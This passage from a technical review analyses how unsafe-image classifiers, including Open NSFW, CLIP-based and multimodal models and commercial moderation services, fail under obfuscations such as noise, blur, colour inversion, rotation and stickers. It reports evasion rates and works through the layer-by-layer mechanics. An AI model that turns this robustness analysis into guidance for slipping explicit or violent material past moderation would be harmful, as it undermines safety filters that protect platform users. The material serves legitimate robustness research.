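*UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) evaluates classifiers that people use to find unsafe pictures. Its dataset contains about 10,000 real photographs and AI-generated images in 11 categories, from sexual content and violence to spam. Three of the researchers labelled the images, and their agreement was only moderate (0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), which shows how uncertain the category "unsafe" can be.

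The robustness test covered seven open classifiers. For each one, Qu and colleagues drew 500 images that it had classified correctly, repeated the draw three times, and altered the images with either random noise or optimised perturbations. Both kinds of change had the same very small limit, 1% of the brightness range per pixel. The measure is robust accuracy, the share of these images that the classifier still gets right. For real photographs, the results were:

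| Classifiers | Random noise | PGD, a search of up to 100 steps | Mean of three optimised methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet (convolutional) | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Four classifiers built on CLIP | 99.9–100% | 0–0.2% | 22–34% |
| Two multimodal models | 94.5–99.5% | 47–71% | 42–65% |

The means in the last column leave out random noise. Qu and colleagues include it in their averages, which makes the classifiers look more robust. For example, NudeNet's average on photographs is 30% with noise included and 7% without it.

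Random noise at this limit had almost no effect, while optimised perturbations of the same size nearly always fooled the five conventional classifiers. These results are weak evidence about obfuscation, which has no such limit. The tiny noise here barely affected NudeNet, but the stronger noise in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* cut its confidence by two thirds. The two papers may have used different versions of NudeNet.

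Qu and colleagues attribute the differences between classifiers to pretraining. NudeNet learned from 160,000 labelled images, while CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. But NudeNet also differs from the others in architecture, and it did no worse than the CLIP-based classifiers under PGD, where all five fell to about zero. The multimodal models held up better, perhaps partly because they are harder to attack, as the search has to change a written answer instead of a single score.

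Further training made one of the two multimodal models, LLaVA, even more robust. Qu and colleagues trained it on most of their labelled images and tested it on the rest. Its robust accuracy under the three optimised methods averaged 94%, compared with 57% to 65% for the original model on the two halves of the collection.

A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer to obfuscation. Qu and colleagues redrew unsafe photographs in the style of oil paintings, at six strengths, or rearranged them into grids. They checked the results by eye and discarded any picture whose content had changed, which left 17 photographs and 153 altered versions. NudeNet and two classifiers built on CLIP generally made more mistakes as the painting effect grew stronger and the grid finer. The sample is very small, and it included only photographs that the classifiers had originally got right, so accuracy could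 only fall. However, the check by eye makes it less likely that the mistakes came from unrecognisable pictures.

### Commercial services in 2026

For their study of commercial moderation services, published in July 2026, Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to three of them. If $f$ is a service's decision and $T$ one of the seven transformations they tested, the unsafe-to-safe rate is

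$$U(T)=\frac{\#\{x: f(x)=\text{unsafe and } f(T(x))=\text{safe}\}}{\#\{x: f(x)=\text{unsafe}\}}$$

The formula starts from each service's own decision on the clean picture, not a human label. If a service's policy permits a picture and the service passes the clean version, the formula rightly leaves that picture out, because passing the distorted version is not an evasion. But if the service wrongly flags a permitted picture and then passes the distorted version, the formula counts the correction as a successful attack.

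The tests in this section score robustness so differently that their percentages cannot be compared directly. For example, suppose a hypothetical classifier is tested on 100 violating and 100 permitted images. Before distortion, it flags 90 of the violating images and 10 of the permitted ones. After distortion, it flags 65 violating images (63 of the original 90, plus 2 it had missed) and 6 of the 10 permitted images it had flagged before.

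| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90 of 100 before, 65 of 100 after | Falls from 90% to 65% |
| Unsafe-to-safe rate, as in the 2026 audit | 27 violating and 4 permitted images, out of 100 flagged | 31% |
| Robust accuracy, as in *UnsafeBench* | 153 still correct, out of 180 correct before | 85% |
| Accuracy with equal class weights, as in the 2023 benchmark but with one obfuscation | Mean of 65% and 94% | 79.5% |

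Qu and colleagues define the attack success rate as one minus robust accuracy, which is 15% here. Alecci and colleagues use the same name for a quantity that comes to 31%.

Alecci and colleagues compared the three services on 1,000 pornographic images, of which the services flagged between 91% and 98.5% when unaltered. Three of the transformations have no adjustable strength. Converting the images to greyscale gave unsafe-to-safe rates of 1.1% to 4.2% across the services, swapping the colour channels gave 0.8% to 3.1%, and inverting the colours gave 6.3% to 44.0%. The smallest of these rates amounts to eight images, and the paper describes no control that resubmitted unaltered images to measure how often decisions change anyway. The rates near 1% may therefore partly reflect such instability, but it is unlikely to explain the higher rates for inversion.

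Differences between the services are harder to interpret because the services use different thresholds. One returns a yes-or-no decision. For another, the researchers treated any warning label as "unsafe", and for the third they required a rating of at least "likely". The ranges therefore describe the services as the researchers configured them, not the strength of the underlying models.

The four blur and noise transformations can be applied at different strengths, so Alecci and colleagues used an index called MS-SSIM to keep the comparison fair. It compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures at several scales, and equals 1 when they are identical. For each picture, they used the strongest distortion they had tried that kept the index above a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 0.6, scattering black and white pixels over the pictures gave unsafe-to-safe rates of 30% to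 46%.

The index does not measure whether people can recognise the content. An inverted picture scores very low on this kind of measure, yet a viewer can usually tell what it shows. A picture can also score high even though a small but decisive part of it has become unreadable. Alecci and colleagues describe the altered pictures as recognisable but report no study in which people had to identify them.

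For one of the services, they then looked for the weakest distortion that reversed each decision. Between 86% and 100% of the flagged pictures passed at some strength within the tested range, depending on the transformation. They set no limit here on the damage to the picture, so the 100% may include pictures that nobody could recognise. For both kinds of noise, the typical picture passed at about 40% of the maximum strength, but that figure depends on where the researchers set the maximum.

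Inverting the colours reversed 8% of the same service's decisions on the pornographic images, but 21% on a collection of memes and 35% on pictures from *UnsafeBench* that showed sexual content, violence or self-harm. Among the *UnsafeBench* pictures, decisions about self-harm were the least stable and those about violence were generally the most stable.

Content may not be the only reason. The service flagged 91% of the pornographic images when clean, but only 23% of the *UnsafeBench* selection and 12% of the memes. Many of the images it flagged in those last two sets may have been borderline cases, where a small change in score is enough to reverse the decision. The meme results need particular care because researchers assembled that collection to study hateful content, but according to the service's documentation, it checks for hate only in text submitted as text. It therefore probably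 flagged 1,337 of the memes for something other than hate.

Alecci and colleagues conclude that replacing older classifiers with services built on large general models does not by itself make moderation secure. Their results support that conclusion but do not show whether the change has helped, because the study did not test an older classifier on the same pictures. Two of the three providers do not disclose their architecture, so the results cannot be attributed to convolutional layers or to their absence. Outside researchers can measure how often these services change their decisions, but to find out why, they need a network whose weights are available, such as Open NSFW.

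## What each obfuscation does to the first layer

Open NSFW's first convolutional layer is the easiest part of the network to analyse, because its 64 filters act directly on the picture. Their weights show which patches they respond to, and their outputs are weighted sums of pixel values, so simple arithmetic is enough to work out the effect of most obfuscations.

### What the filters respond to

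A filter's output is largest when the patch beneath it is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. In most first-layer filters, the positive and negative weights roughly cancel, so a patch of uniform colour gives an output near zero. These filters respond mainly to edges, fine light and dark stripes, and contrasts between colours.

Training tends to produce these filters whatever the network's task. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) compares them to the Sobel filter, a hand-designed edge detector. Many also resemble Gabor filters, which are patches of parallel stripes that fade towards the border. *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs* (2026) gives the formula:

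$$G(x,y)=A\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{x^2+y^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\theta+y\sin\theta)-\phi\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the width of one light-dark cycle in pixels, $\theta$ is the direction across the stripes, $\sigma$ is the size of the patch and $A$ is its strength. The phase $\phi$ shifts the stripes sideways. At $\phi=0$ a stripe runs through the centre, so the filter responds to lines. At $\phi=\pi/2$ the centre falls between a light stripe and a dark one, so the filter responds to edges. Trained networks usually contain Gabor filters in pairs with the same weights but opposite signs, so an edge that rectification removes from one channel can survive in the other.

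Real filters can be messier than the formula. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) found noisy, fine-grained patterns in the first layer of an ordinary 34-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They also trained networks of the same design to imitate one that had learned from an event camera, a sensor that records only changes in brightness. The filters of these networks, especially one trained by imitation alone, were smoother and fell into three types: broad patches of a single colour, contrasts between opposing colours, and Gabor-like edge detectors. Open NSFW was also first trained on ImageNet, so its filters are probably of similar kinds, though later training on pornographic pictures may have changed them.

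### One edge filter

The Sobel filter for vertical edges is small enough to work through by hand:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&0&1\\-2&0&2\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The filter outputs 0 over an area of uniform brightness. At a vertical edge between black and white, the weights on the white side add up to 4 and the black side contributes nothing, so the output is 4. The outputs along a row that crosses the edge are 0, 4, 4, 0. An edge with one-tenth of the contrast gives 0.4.

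Now suppose someone adds independent random noise to every pixel, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The noise in the output then has a standard deviation of

$$0.1\times\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2+1^2+2^2+1^2}=0.1\times\sqrt{12}\approx 0.35$$

The full-contrast edge still stands out. The faint edge is nearly lost, because its response of 0.4 is barely above the typical noise. If the noise follows a normal distribution, about one flat position in eight will give a response above 0.4 by chance.

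A 3-by-3 box blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. It turns the sharp step 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 into the ramp 0, 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1, 1, and the filter's outputs across the edge become 1.33, 2.67, 2.67, 1.33. Blur lowers the peak response to an isolated edge by a third and makes the response twice as wide, but the outputs still add up to 8. It weakens the response to thin lines more, because the responses to a line's two sides have opposite signs and partly cancel. For a white line one pixel wide on black, the peak falls from 4 to 1.33.

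Making an image half transparent over a plain background averages each brightness value with a constant. This halves every difference in brightness, and the constant doesn't affect the filter's output because the filter's weights add up to zero. The output falls from 4 to 2 for the full-contrast edge and from 0.4 to 0.2 for the faint one. The loss after rectification can be greater than half. If a channel's learned normalisation subtracts 1 from each output before rectification, the result for the full-contrast edge falls from 3 to 1, a loss of two thirds.

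### Why noise does not average out

Random noise is as often negative as positive, so one might expect it to cancel when the last layers average over the whole picture. Rectification prevents this by removing only the negative values, so a flat area that gave 0 before now gives, on average,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,n)]=\frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx 0.4\,s$$

where $n$ is normally distributed noise in the filter's output and $s$ its standard deviation. With $s$ at 0.35, the average is 0.14.

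Max pooling increases the response to noise further, because it keeps the largest of nine neighbouring values. If the nine were independent, their maximum would average about 1.49 standard deviations, or 0.51. Neighbouring outputs share some pixels, so the true figure is a little lower, but still above the 0.4 that the faint edge gives in a clean picture. A blank wall in a noisy photograph therefore produces a positive response almost everywhere, as if it were covered in faint edges, and this response passes to the following layers.

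The strength of this effect depends on each channel's learned offset. In a channel that subtracts 1 before rectification, the noise has to exceed 1 to get through, which happens at only about one position in 500. But that channel also discards the faint edge when the picture is clean, so a network that learns to suppress weak noise this way also loses weak detail.

The Sobel filter exaggerates how fragile Open NSFW's first layer is, because that layer's 7-by-7 filters average over more pixels. For example, a filter with three columns of −1, a middle column of zeros and three columns of +1, repeated for all three colours, would give 6.3 at the faint edge. If the noise is independent in each colour, its standard deviation in the output is 1.12, so the edge is 5.6 times the noise, compared with 1.15 times for Sobel. The 3-by-3 blur lowers the edge's peak by 11%, compared with 33% for Sobel.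 So noise and blur do most damage to the filters that respond to the finest detail.

The effect also depends on the size of the upload, because the program shrinks larger pictures before the network receives them. If it shrinks a picture to a quarter of its width by averaging blocks of 16 pixels, the standard deviation of independent noise falls to a quarter, and a blur 3 pixels wide becomes narrower than one pixel. A distortion that is severe in a small picture can therefore have almost no effect on the first layer in a large one.

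### Changes of colour

Take a filter that subtracts green from red. On a pixel with red 0.8, green 0.6 and blue 0.5, it gives 0.2. A standard conversion to greyscale sets all three colours to about 0.65, and the filter gives 0, as it does on any grey image. (Open NSFW's preparation step subtracts a different average from each colour, so its equivalent is a constant instead of 0. But the constant is the same for every grey picture and says nothing about the content.)

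Greyscale leaves edges between light and dark largely intact but removes edges between colours of equal brightness. The effect on ordinary object recognition is moderate. When Kihara and colleagues converted ImageNet's test photographs to greyscale, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy fell less, from 69.7% to 64.6%, for a network that had partly learned to imitate the event-camera model.

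A tint can change a colour filter's output more than greyscale does. Suppose the tint puts the grey value of 0.65 into one colour channel and sets the others to zero. The red-minus-green filter then gives +0.65 for a red tint and −0.65 for a green one, and rectification turns the negative value into 0. This fits the scores Yuan and colleagues measured, which were lowest for green and highest for red, but they did not check whether such filters caused the difference.

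Inverting the colours replaces each value $x$ with $1-x$, which reverses the sign of the response from every filter whose weights sum to zero. Edges stay in place, but filters with the opposite weights now respond to them, where such filters exist. Inversion therefore disturbs both edge and colour filters, whereas greyscale mainly disturbs colour filters. The commercial services tested in 2026 also changed more decisions under inversion than under greyscale, though they may not use convolutional layers.

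### Texture, rotation and occlusion

A texture overlay adds edges of its own. A filter's output for the sum of two images is the sum of its outputs for each, so if the mortar lines in a brick pattern are 0.3 brighter than the bricks, the Sobel filter's output changes by 1.2 at their edges, three times its response to the faint edge. Unlike noise, the added edges form continuous lines, so nothing in the first layer distinguishes them from the outlines of real objects. Overlaying a half-transparent picture has a similar effect, because it halves the filter's responses to the original picture and adds half of its responses to the overlay.

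Rotation moves responses from one filter to another. A 90-degree turn makes the vertical edge horizontal, so the original Sobel filter gives 0 along it, while a copy of the filter turned by 90 degrees gives 4. On a sharp diagonal edge, both give 3. A trained network may not have an exact rotated copy of every filter, so rotation can lose some information even when the edges in the picture are as strong as before.

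The right-angle rotation therefore changes the output of these two filters at least as much as the diagonal one does. But in the 2019 test only the oblique rotations lowered the scores, so a large change in the first layer doesn't always lower the score.

Occlusion replaces the responses in one place and leaves the rest intact. In Open NSFW, each value after the first max pooling depends on a patch only 11 pixels wide. In the prepared picture, a square sticker 40 pixels wide covers 3% of the area and can affect only about 5% of the pooled values in each channel, including some that respond to the sticker's outline. The rest stay the same because the normalisation uses stored averages. If detection fails, the sticker must have hidden something important or added something misleading.

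### Noise, blur and texture as frequencies

Fourier analysis describes noise, blur and texture in the same terms. It represents a picture as a sum of waves, which are regular light and dark stripes of every width and direction. Broad, low-frequency stripes carry shading and overall layout, while narrow, high-frequency stripes carry fine detail. A sharp edge contains waves of all widths, lined up so that they go from dark to light at the same place.

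A convolution doesn't change the width or direction of a wave, only its strength and position. The factor by which it multiplies the strength of each wave is the filter's frequency response. For stripes that alternate from left to right with $f$ cycles per pixel, the responses of the Sobel filter and the box blur are

$$|H(f)|=8\,|\sin 2\pi f|\qquad\text{and}\qquad |B(f)|=\tfrac13\,|1+2\cos 2\pi f|$$

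The combined effect of the blur and the filter is the product of the two. For waves that vary between 0 and 1 in brightness, the strength of the output is:

| Width of one cycle | Sobel output, sharp | Share the blur keeps | Sobel output, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 1.53 | 95% | 1.45 |
| 8 pixels | 2.83 | 80% | 2.28 |
| 4 pixels | 4.00 | 33% | 1.33 |
| 3 pixels | 3.46 | 0% | 0 |

The blur barely changes the broad stripes, removes two thirds of those the filter is most sensitive to, and eliminates the narrowest ones.

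Independent noise has, on average, the same strength at every frequency. The Sobel filter's squared response, averaged over all frequencies and directions, is 12, which is the 12 under the square root in the noise calculation. Photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies, so noise overwhelms their fine detail first. A texture overlay adds strength at the frequencies of its pattern, often including many high ones. Yuan and colleagues say that in the obfuscations they collected, noise and texture add high-frequency signals that make edges hard to extract, and blur weakens the high frequencies already there.

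The frequency account explains other obfuscations less well. Transparency over a plain background weakens all frequencies in the same proportion, so most of what it removes is low-frequency. Removing colour can leave the frequencies of the brightness pattern unchanged.

The idea that frequency explains how distortions affect networks comes largely from research on object recognition. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested networks on ImageNet photographs stripped of all but their highest frequencies. Accuracy could still exceed 50%, although the remaining detail was almost invisible to people. This shows that fine detail contains useful information, but it doesn't show that an ordinary network relies on it. If a classifier does rely on fine detail, a distortion can destroy that detail while leaving the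 picture clear to a viewer.

To test ordinary networks, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to each picture:

$$\tilde X_{ij}=X+r\,v\,U_{ij}$$

Here $X$ is the picture, $U_{ij}$ is a wave with frequency $i$ in one direction and $j$ in the other, $v$ is the wave's strength, and $r$ is randomly +1 or −1. A Fourier heat map plots the error rate for every wave on a grid. A normally trained network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. At a high enough strength, certain single waves reduced ImageNet accuracy to below 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

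An appendix applies the method to individual layers. For layer $h$ with output $z_h$, it averages the size of the change over $n$ pictures:

$$Z_h(i,j)=\frac1n\sum_{\ell=1}^{n}\bigl\|z_h(X^{(\ell)})-z_h(\tilde X_{ij}^{(\ell)})\bigr\|$$

In the first convolution, before rectification, the picture itself cancels out of this expression. Only the filtered wave remains, so for greyscale pictures, and ignoring the borders, the heat map is the combined frequency response of the layer's filters:

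$$Z_1(i,j)\approx v\sqrt{\sum_k |H_k(i,j)|^2}$$

This means the heat map depends only on the weights, at least in the first layer. Yin and colleagues plotted such maps for the first convolution, three later stages and the final output of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs only 32 pixels wide.

They also tested whether frequency explains the mixed results of training on noisy pictures. When they trained a ResNet-50 on images with added random noise, its accuracy on noisy ImageNet photographs rose from 45% to 70%. Accuracy on low-contrast photographs fell from 44% to 36%, and on foggy ones from 57% to 47%. Fog and lost contrast change mostly low frequencies, which the network had apparently come to depend on more by learning to ignore fine detail.

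One experiment by Yin and colleagues went against the theory. They made artificial noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. Accuracy on the most heavily fogged CIFAR-10 pictures fell from 74% to 46%. They suspect that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs contain so much of their information at low frequencies. A spectrum also leaves out how the waves line up, which distinguishes an edge from random noise of the same strength, so two obfuscations with identical spectra can have different effects.

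### Later work on frequency

Researchers still use Fourier heat maps. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) applies them to networks from which most of the weights have been removed. But it is hard to say in general which frequencies a network needs. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured frequency sensitivity from gradients and found that it depended on the dataset, training method and architecture.

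In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in training, to remove the effect of architecture. They measured how much accuracy each network kept on only the low or only the high frequencies of an image, and compared this with the network's results on distorted photographs, sketches and other tests. Neither measure predicted performance across all the tests. Some relationships also differed between networks trained on optimised perturbations and the rest, so a study of only one group could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

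The effect of an obfuscation also depends on the task. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested networks on texture-based tasks such as classifying tissue samples and fabrics. Mild blur made little difference, while mild fog lowered accuracy by as much as 70%. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025) starts from the common view that texture lies mainly in high frequencies and shape in low ones, which might suggest that blur does the most harm on texture tasks. But these networks had learned to rely on a few very low frequencies, which carry things like background shading, even though the finer detail was more informative. Removing those low frequencies in training and testing improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%.

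It is unclear which pattern a nudity detector follows. Strong blur lowered Open NSFW's scores in the 2019 test, so the network evidently uses some detail that blur removes, but the test didn't show which frequencies matter most.

Edges depend on high frequencies, as Kihara and colleagues found when they added noise near the highest frequency a picture can hold. The ordinary network lost 29.6 percentage points of accuracy. A network trained to partly imitate the event-camera model lost about 12 points, but one trained to imitate a model of edge drawings lost 35.5, so relying on outlines evidently doesn't always protect against fine noise. The network trained on the event-camera model also handled JPEG compression better than the ordinary one, but it did worse with strong pixelation, which breaks outlines into blocks.

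Kihara and colleagues measured how similar neighbouring weights are within each of the network's first-layer filters, and how similar the weights are across the three colours. On both measures, the network was close to the ordinary one. Only the version trained entirely by imitation had clearly smoother filters on average. A network's robustness can therefore change substantially while these summary measures of its first layer change little.

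### The 2019 comparison of feature maps

Yuan and colleagues examined the first layer of Open NSFW itself. They passed an original picture through the network, along with seven versions obfuscated by noise, blur, a green tint, transparency, rotation, texture or occlusion. For each picture, they printed all 64 feature maps after max pooling as a panel of small squares. Each map has 56 by 56 values, so the eight panels contain about 1.6 million values.

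The paper discusses the panels only briefly, as an illustration of how each technique affects the first layer. Its introduction concludes that obfuscation significantly degrades the quality of the edge features the layer extracts. Yuan and colleagues give no numerical measure of the damage, either for a single channel or for the whole layer. They also published no panels for other pictures, so the figure cannot show how much the effect varies between pictures.

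"Degrades" has no exact meaning without a measure, and judging by the arithmetic, it seems to fit some of the seven obfuscations better than others. Noise hides weak edges, blur lowers and widens responses, and transparency shrinks them. Rotation mostly moves responses to new places and other channels, and occlusion leaves nearly all of them unchanged. A simple distance between the original and altered maps would not measure degradation reliably, because it would be large for a rotated picture even if every edge were as clear as before, and small for a sticker that covered the one decisive part.

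How the maps are displayed can also mislead. If a program stretches each map to run from black to white, a map whose values have all halved looks identical to the original, and faint noise in an otherwise empty map becomes easy to see. Yuan and colleagues do not explain how they scaled their maps.

Results from other networks agree in part. *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reports that noise visibly altered the first layer's responses and that many early filters responded to it. Blur altered the first layer's responses only slightly, but even moderate blur reduced the networks' accuracy a good deal, so judging by the first layer alone would have underestimated blur's effect.

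A network can also classify a picture correctly when its early feature maps have changed. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (2016) compares feature maps for sharp and blurred versions of an example picture in VGG-16, an older convolutional network. After further training on a mix of sharp and blurred pictures, the network classified both kinds reliably, yet the maps in its early layers still differed considerably between the two versions. So altered maps like those from Open NSFW do not by themselves explain why a classifier misses a picture. A direct test has to change selected channels and measure the effect on the output, as Coppola and Lee (2024) did for optimised perturbations in *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations*.

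## What happens in the deeper layers

A change in Open NSFW's first layer affects the decision only if it changes the final score. The later layers may weaken it, pass it on or amplify it, depending on how much of the picture each channel draws on and which earlier features it combines.

### How receptive fields grow

The receptive field of an activation is the patch of the picture that can influence it. Every convolution or pooling step with a window wider than one position enlarges it:

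$$r_\ell=r_{\ell-1}+(k_\ell-1)\,d_{\ell-1},\qquad d_\ell=d_{\ell-1}\,s_\ell$$

Here $r_\ell$ is the width of the receptive field after layer $\ell$, $k_\ell$ the width of the filter or pooling window, $s_\ell$ the step length, and $d_\ell$ the distance in input pixels between neighbouring activations. Both $r$ and $d$ start at 1. The first convolution in Open NSFW gives $r=7$ and $d=2$, and the max pooling after it gives $r=11$ and $d=4$.

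The table also shows how far the effect of a 40-pixel-wide sticker in the centre of the picture could spread. It assumes that the first convolution in each of stages 2 to 4 moves two positions at a time.

| After | Width of receptive field | Share of activations the sticker can affect |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 pixels | 4% |
| Max pooling | 11 pixels | 5% |
| Residual stage 1 | 35 pixels | 11% |
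| Residual stage 2 | 99 pixels | 38% |
| Residual stage 3 | 291 pixels | 100% |
| Residual stage 4 | 483 pixels | 100% |

Most of the receptive field's growth comes from the longer steps. A 3-by-3 filter adds 64 pixels to its width in the last stage, where neighbouring activations are 32 pixels apart, but only 8 in stage 1. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) shortened the steps in two stages of an 18-layer ResNet. Its receptive field then did not cover a 32-pixel-wide picture until the sixteenth layer.

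These widths are upper limits. The shortcut around each residual block also carries values from smaller patches, and pixels near the edge of a receptive field usually have less influence because they reach the activation through fewer paths.

### From edges to parts

A later channel forms a weighted sum of many earlier channels at neighbouring positions. Suppose a later channel adds the responses of a vertical-edge channel and a horizontal-edge channel, subtracts 4 and replaces any negative result with 0. If both responses are 3, the output is 2, but if only one of those edges is present, the output is 0. The channel therefore responds to a corner but not to a single edge. Another channel might add up many similar responses across a patch and so respond to a texture such as fur.

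Channels in deeper layers have wider receptive fields, so they can respond to larger arrangements. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual account, in which middle layers recognise parts such as wheels and later layers combine them into objects. Visualisations of late channels often do highlight parts. In a picture of several objects, the last layers can also combine evidence about the whole scene.

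A network doesn't necessarily use everything in its receptive field. Geirhos and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with BagNets, versions of the same design with receptive fields limited to a fixed width. The ResNet-50 included the true ImageNet category in its top five guesses for 92.9% of images. The figure was 86.4% for a BagNet limited to patches 33 pixels wide and 70.0% for one limited to 9 pixels. Small patches evidently contain a lot of information about the category, so a network can do well without learning much about overall layout.

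### A noisy, an occluded and a rotated picture

Noise, a sticker and a rotation all change the first convolution's output, because that layer acts directly on the altered pixels. They differ in how much of that output they change and in the layer at which the change begins to matter. The explanation below for occlusion and rotation is inferred from the architecture, not from recordings of the layers.

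Noise fills the first layer's feature maps with faint false edges. Middle-layer channels that combine edges into lines and textures then receive both these false edges and weakened real ones. They may therefore respond to a smooth surface as they would to a rough one, and late channels that depend on smoothness may respond less.

**Occlusion** by the 40-pixel sticker changes very little of the first layer's output. During stage 3, its influence can spread to the whole grid, though the largest changes probably stay near the sticker. If the sticker covers a decisive part, the important loss is in the middle or late channel that would have responded to it. The first layer's output may not show that this area mattered more than any other.

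**Rotation** by a right angle keeps the edges but moves their responses to new positions and channels. A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so moving an object mostly just moves its responses. But it doesn't apply rotated copies of the filter, so a middle channel that detects one edge above another will respond differently when the edges are side by side. The network needs other channels to detect the rotated arrangement. If it learned them during training, late channels can respond similarly to the original and rotated images, and the final average discards the positions of those responses.

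This may explain why scores recovered at right angles in Yuan and colleagues' 2019 test, but the test does not show at which layer the two pictures became similar again.

### Normalisation with statistics that no longer fit

Open NSFW normalises each channel with a mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ stored from training. If a distortion changes the channel's actual mean to $\mu'$ and its standard deviation to $\sigma'$, the normalised values have

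$$\text{mean}=\beta+\gamma\,\frac{\mu'-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad \text{standard deviation}=|\gamma|\,\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}$$

(ignoring the small constant $\varepsilon$). These would be $\beta$ and $|\gamma|$ on average over the training pictures, and the following layers learned their weights for values in that range.

Take a middle-layer channel with a stored mean of 2, a stored standard deviation of 1, $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$. It gives 2 on the background of a clean picture and 4 on a relevant body part. Noise can push all its values up or down, depending on the signs of its weights:

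| Picture | Background, before normalisation | Background, after rectification | Body part, before normalisation | Body part, after rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Noise adds 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| Noise subtracts 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

After the upward shift, the background responds almost as strongly as the body part did in the clean picture. After the downward shift, the body part loses three quarters of its response. Subtracting the noisy picture's own mean would remove either shift, so replacing the stored statistics is one way to test this explanation. Replacing them would not restore details that the noise had hidden.

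The error can recur because every later convolution has its own stored statistics. The shortcuts can also carry a shift past several layers before it combines with another shift. However, a clean picture of an unusual scene may also differ from the training average. The arithmetic shows that a mismatch can cause errors, but not how much of a detector's failure the mismatch accounts for.

### What pooling removes and what it passes on

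Xu and colleagues analysed pooling at the end of a network, where it reduces each feature map to one number. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change that noise causes at position $i,j$ of a map with $H\times W$ values. If the changes are independent, average zero and lie between $a$ and $b$, the chance that the average changes by at least $t$ satisfies

$$\Pr\left(\left|\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{i,j}\Delta_{ij}\right|\ge t\right)\le 2\exp\left(-\frac{2HW\,t^2}{(b-a)^2}\right)$$

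For max pooling, the corresponding bound is

$$\Pr\left(\max_{i,j}|\Delta_{ij}|\ge t\right)\le\frac{b-a}{t}\sqrt{\tfrac12\ln(2HW)}$$

As the map gets larger, the average-pooling bound falls and the max-pooling bound rises. If the changes are between −1 and 1, the chance that the average moves by 0.5 or more is at most 27% for a 4-by-4 map and 0.4% for a 7-by-7 map, the size of Open NSFW's last maps.

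The max-pooling bound exceeds 1 in both cases, so it gives no information. If the changes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a direct calculation gives an average of 0.88 for the largest of 16 changes and 0.96 for the largest of 49.

To test this, Xu and colleagues passed 1,000 samples of random noise through an untrained network with four convolutional layers. Average pooling left only small changes, which shrank as the maps grew. Max pooling did little to reduce the changes caused by the noise. The clean input was a blank image, which is a hard case for max pooling because it contains nothing to outweigh the noise. In a real picture with one dominant activation, max pooling passes on mainly the change to that activation.

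The researchers also compared trained 18-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 images with optimised perturbations. Enlarging the final feature maps from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 raised accuracy from 53.5% to 55.0% with average pooling, but lowered it from 53.3% to 50.2% with max pooling. These networks had undergone adversarial training, so the figures are only indirect evidence about obfuscation. In a separate test, a network with enlarged maps was also more robust to ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise.

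In Open NSFW, the final averaging reduces random fluctuations but leaves any consistent shift in place. Xu and colleagues assume that the changes average to zero, but rectification can give them a nonzero mean. In the earlier Sobel example, rectified noise on a flat area had a mean of 0.14 and a standard deviation of about 0.20. Averaging 49 independent values of this kind reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03 but leaves the mean at 0.14.

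Averaging also dilutes evidence from small areas. If a channel in a late layer outputs 6 at four of its 49 positions and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.49. If a sticker removes three of those four responses, the average falls to 0.12, whereas max pooling would still give 6. Average pooling can therefore handle partial occlusion worse than max pooling, even though it handles random noise better.

### Combinations with missing features

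A moderate loss in an early layer can become a complete loss in a later one. In the corner example, a blur that reduces both edge responses by a third, from 3 to 2, leaves a sum of 4, and subtracting 4 gives a corner response of 0. Any channel that depends on the corner response then has incomplete input too.

Redundancy can limit the damage. A channel that adds up ten features but needs only six to activate will still activate when a few are missing, and another channel may detect the same part from different features. Whether a network learns such alternatives depends on its training. In the 2016 study of blur in VGG-16, further training made classification reliable even though the early feature maps still differed, so the later layers must have learned to use the altered features.

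### Texture and shape

Which losses matter most depends on which features a network uses. For several years, the best-known evidence on this came from the cue-conflict experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They used a program that redraws one image in the style of another to give photographed objects from 16 categories the textures of other categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They made 1,280 pictures from 160 objects and 48 textures. All four networks in the test had correctly classified the original objects and textures.

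Ten people and the four networks then classified the mixed pictures. If $n_s$ answers match the shape and $n_t$ match the texture, the shape bias is

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

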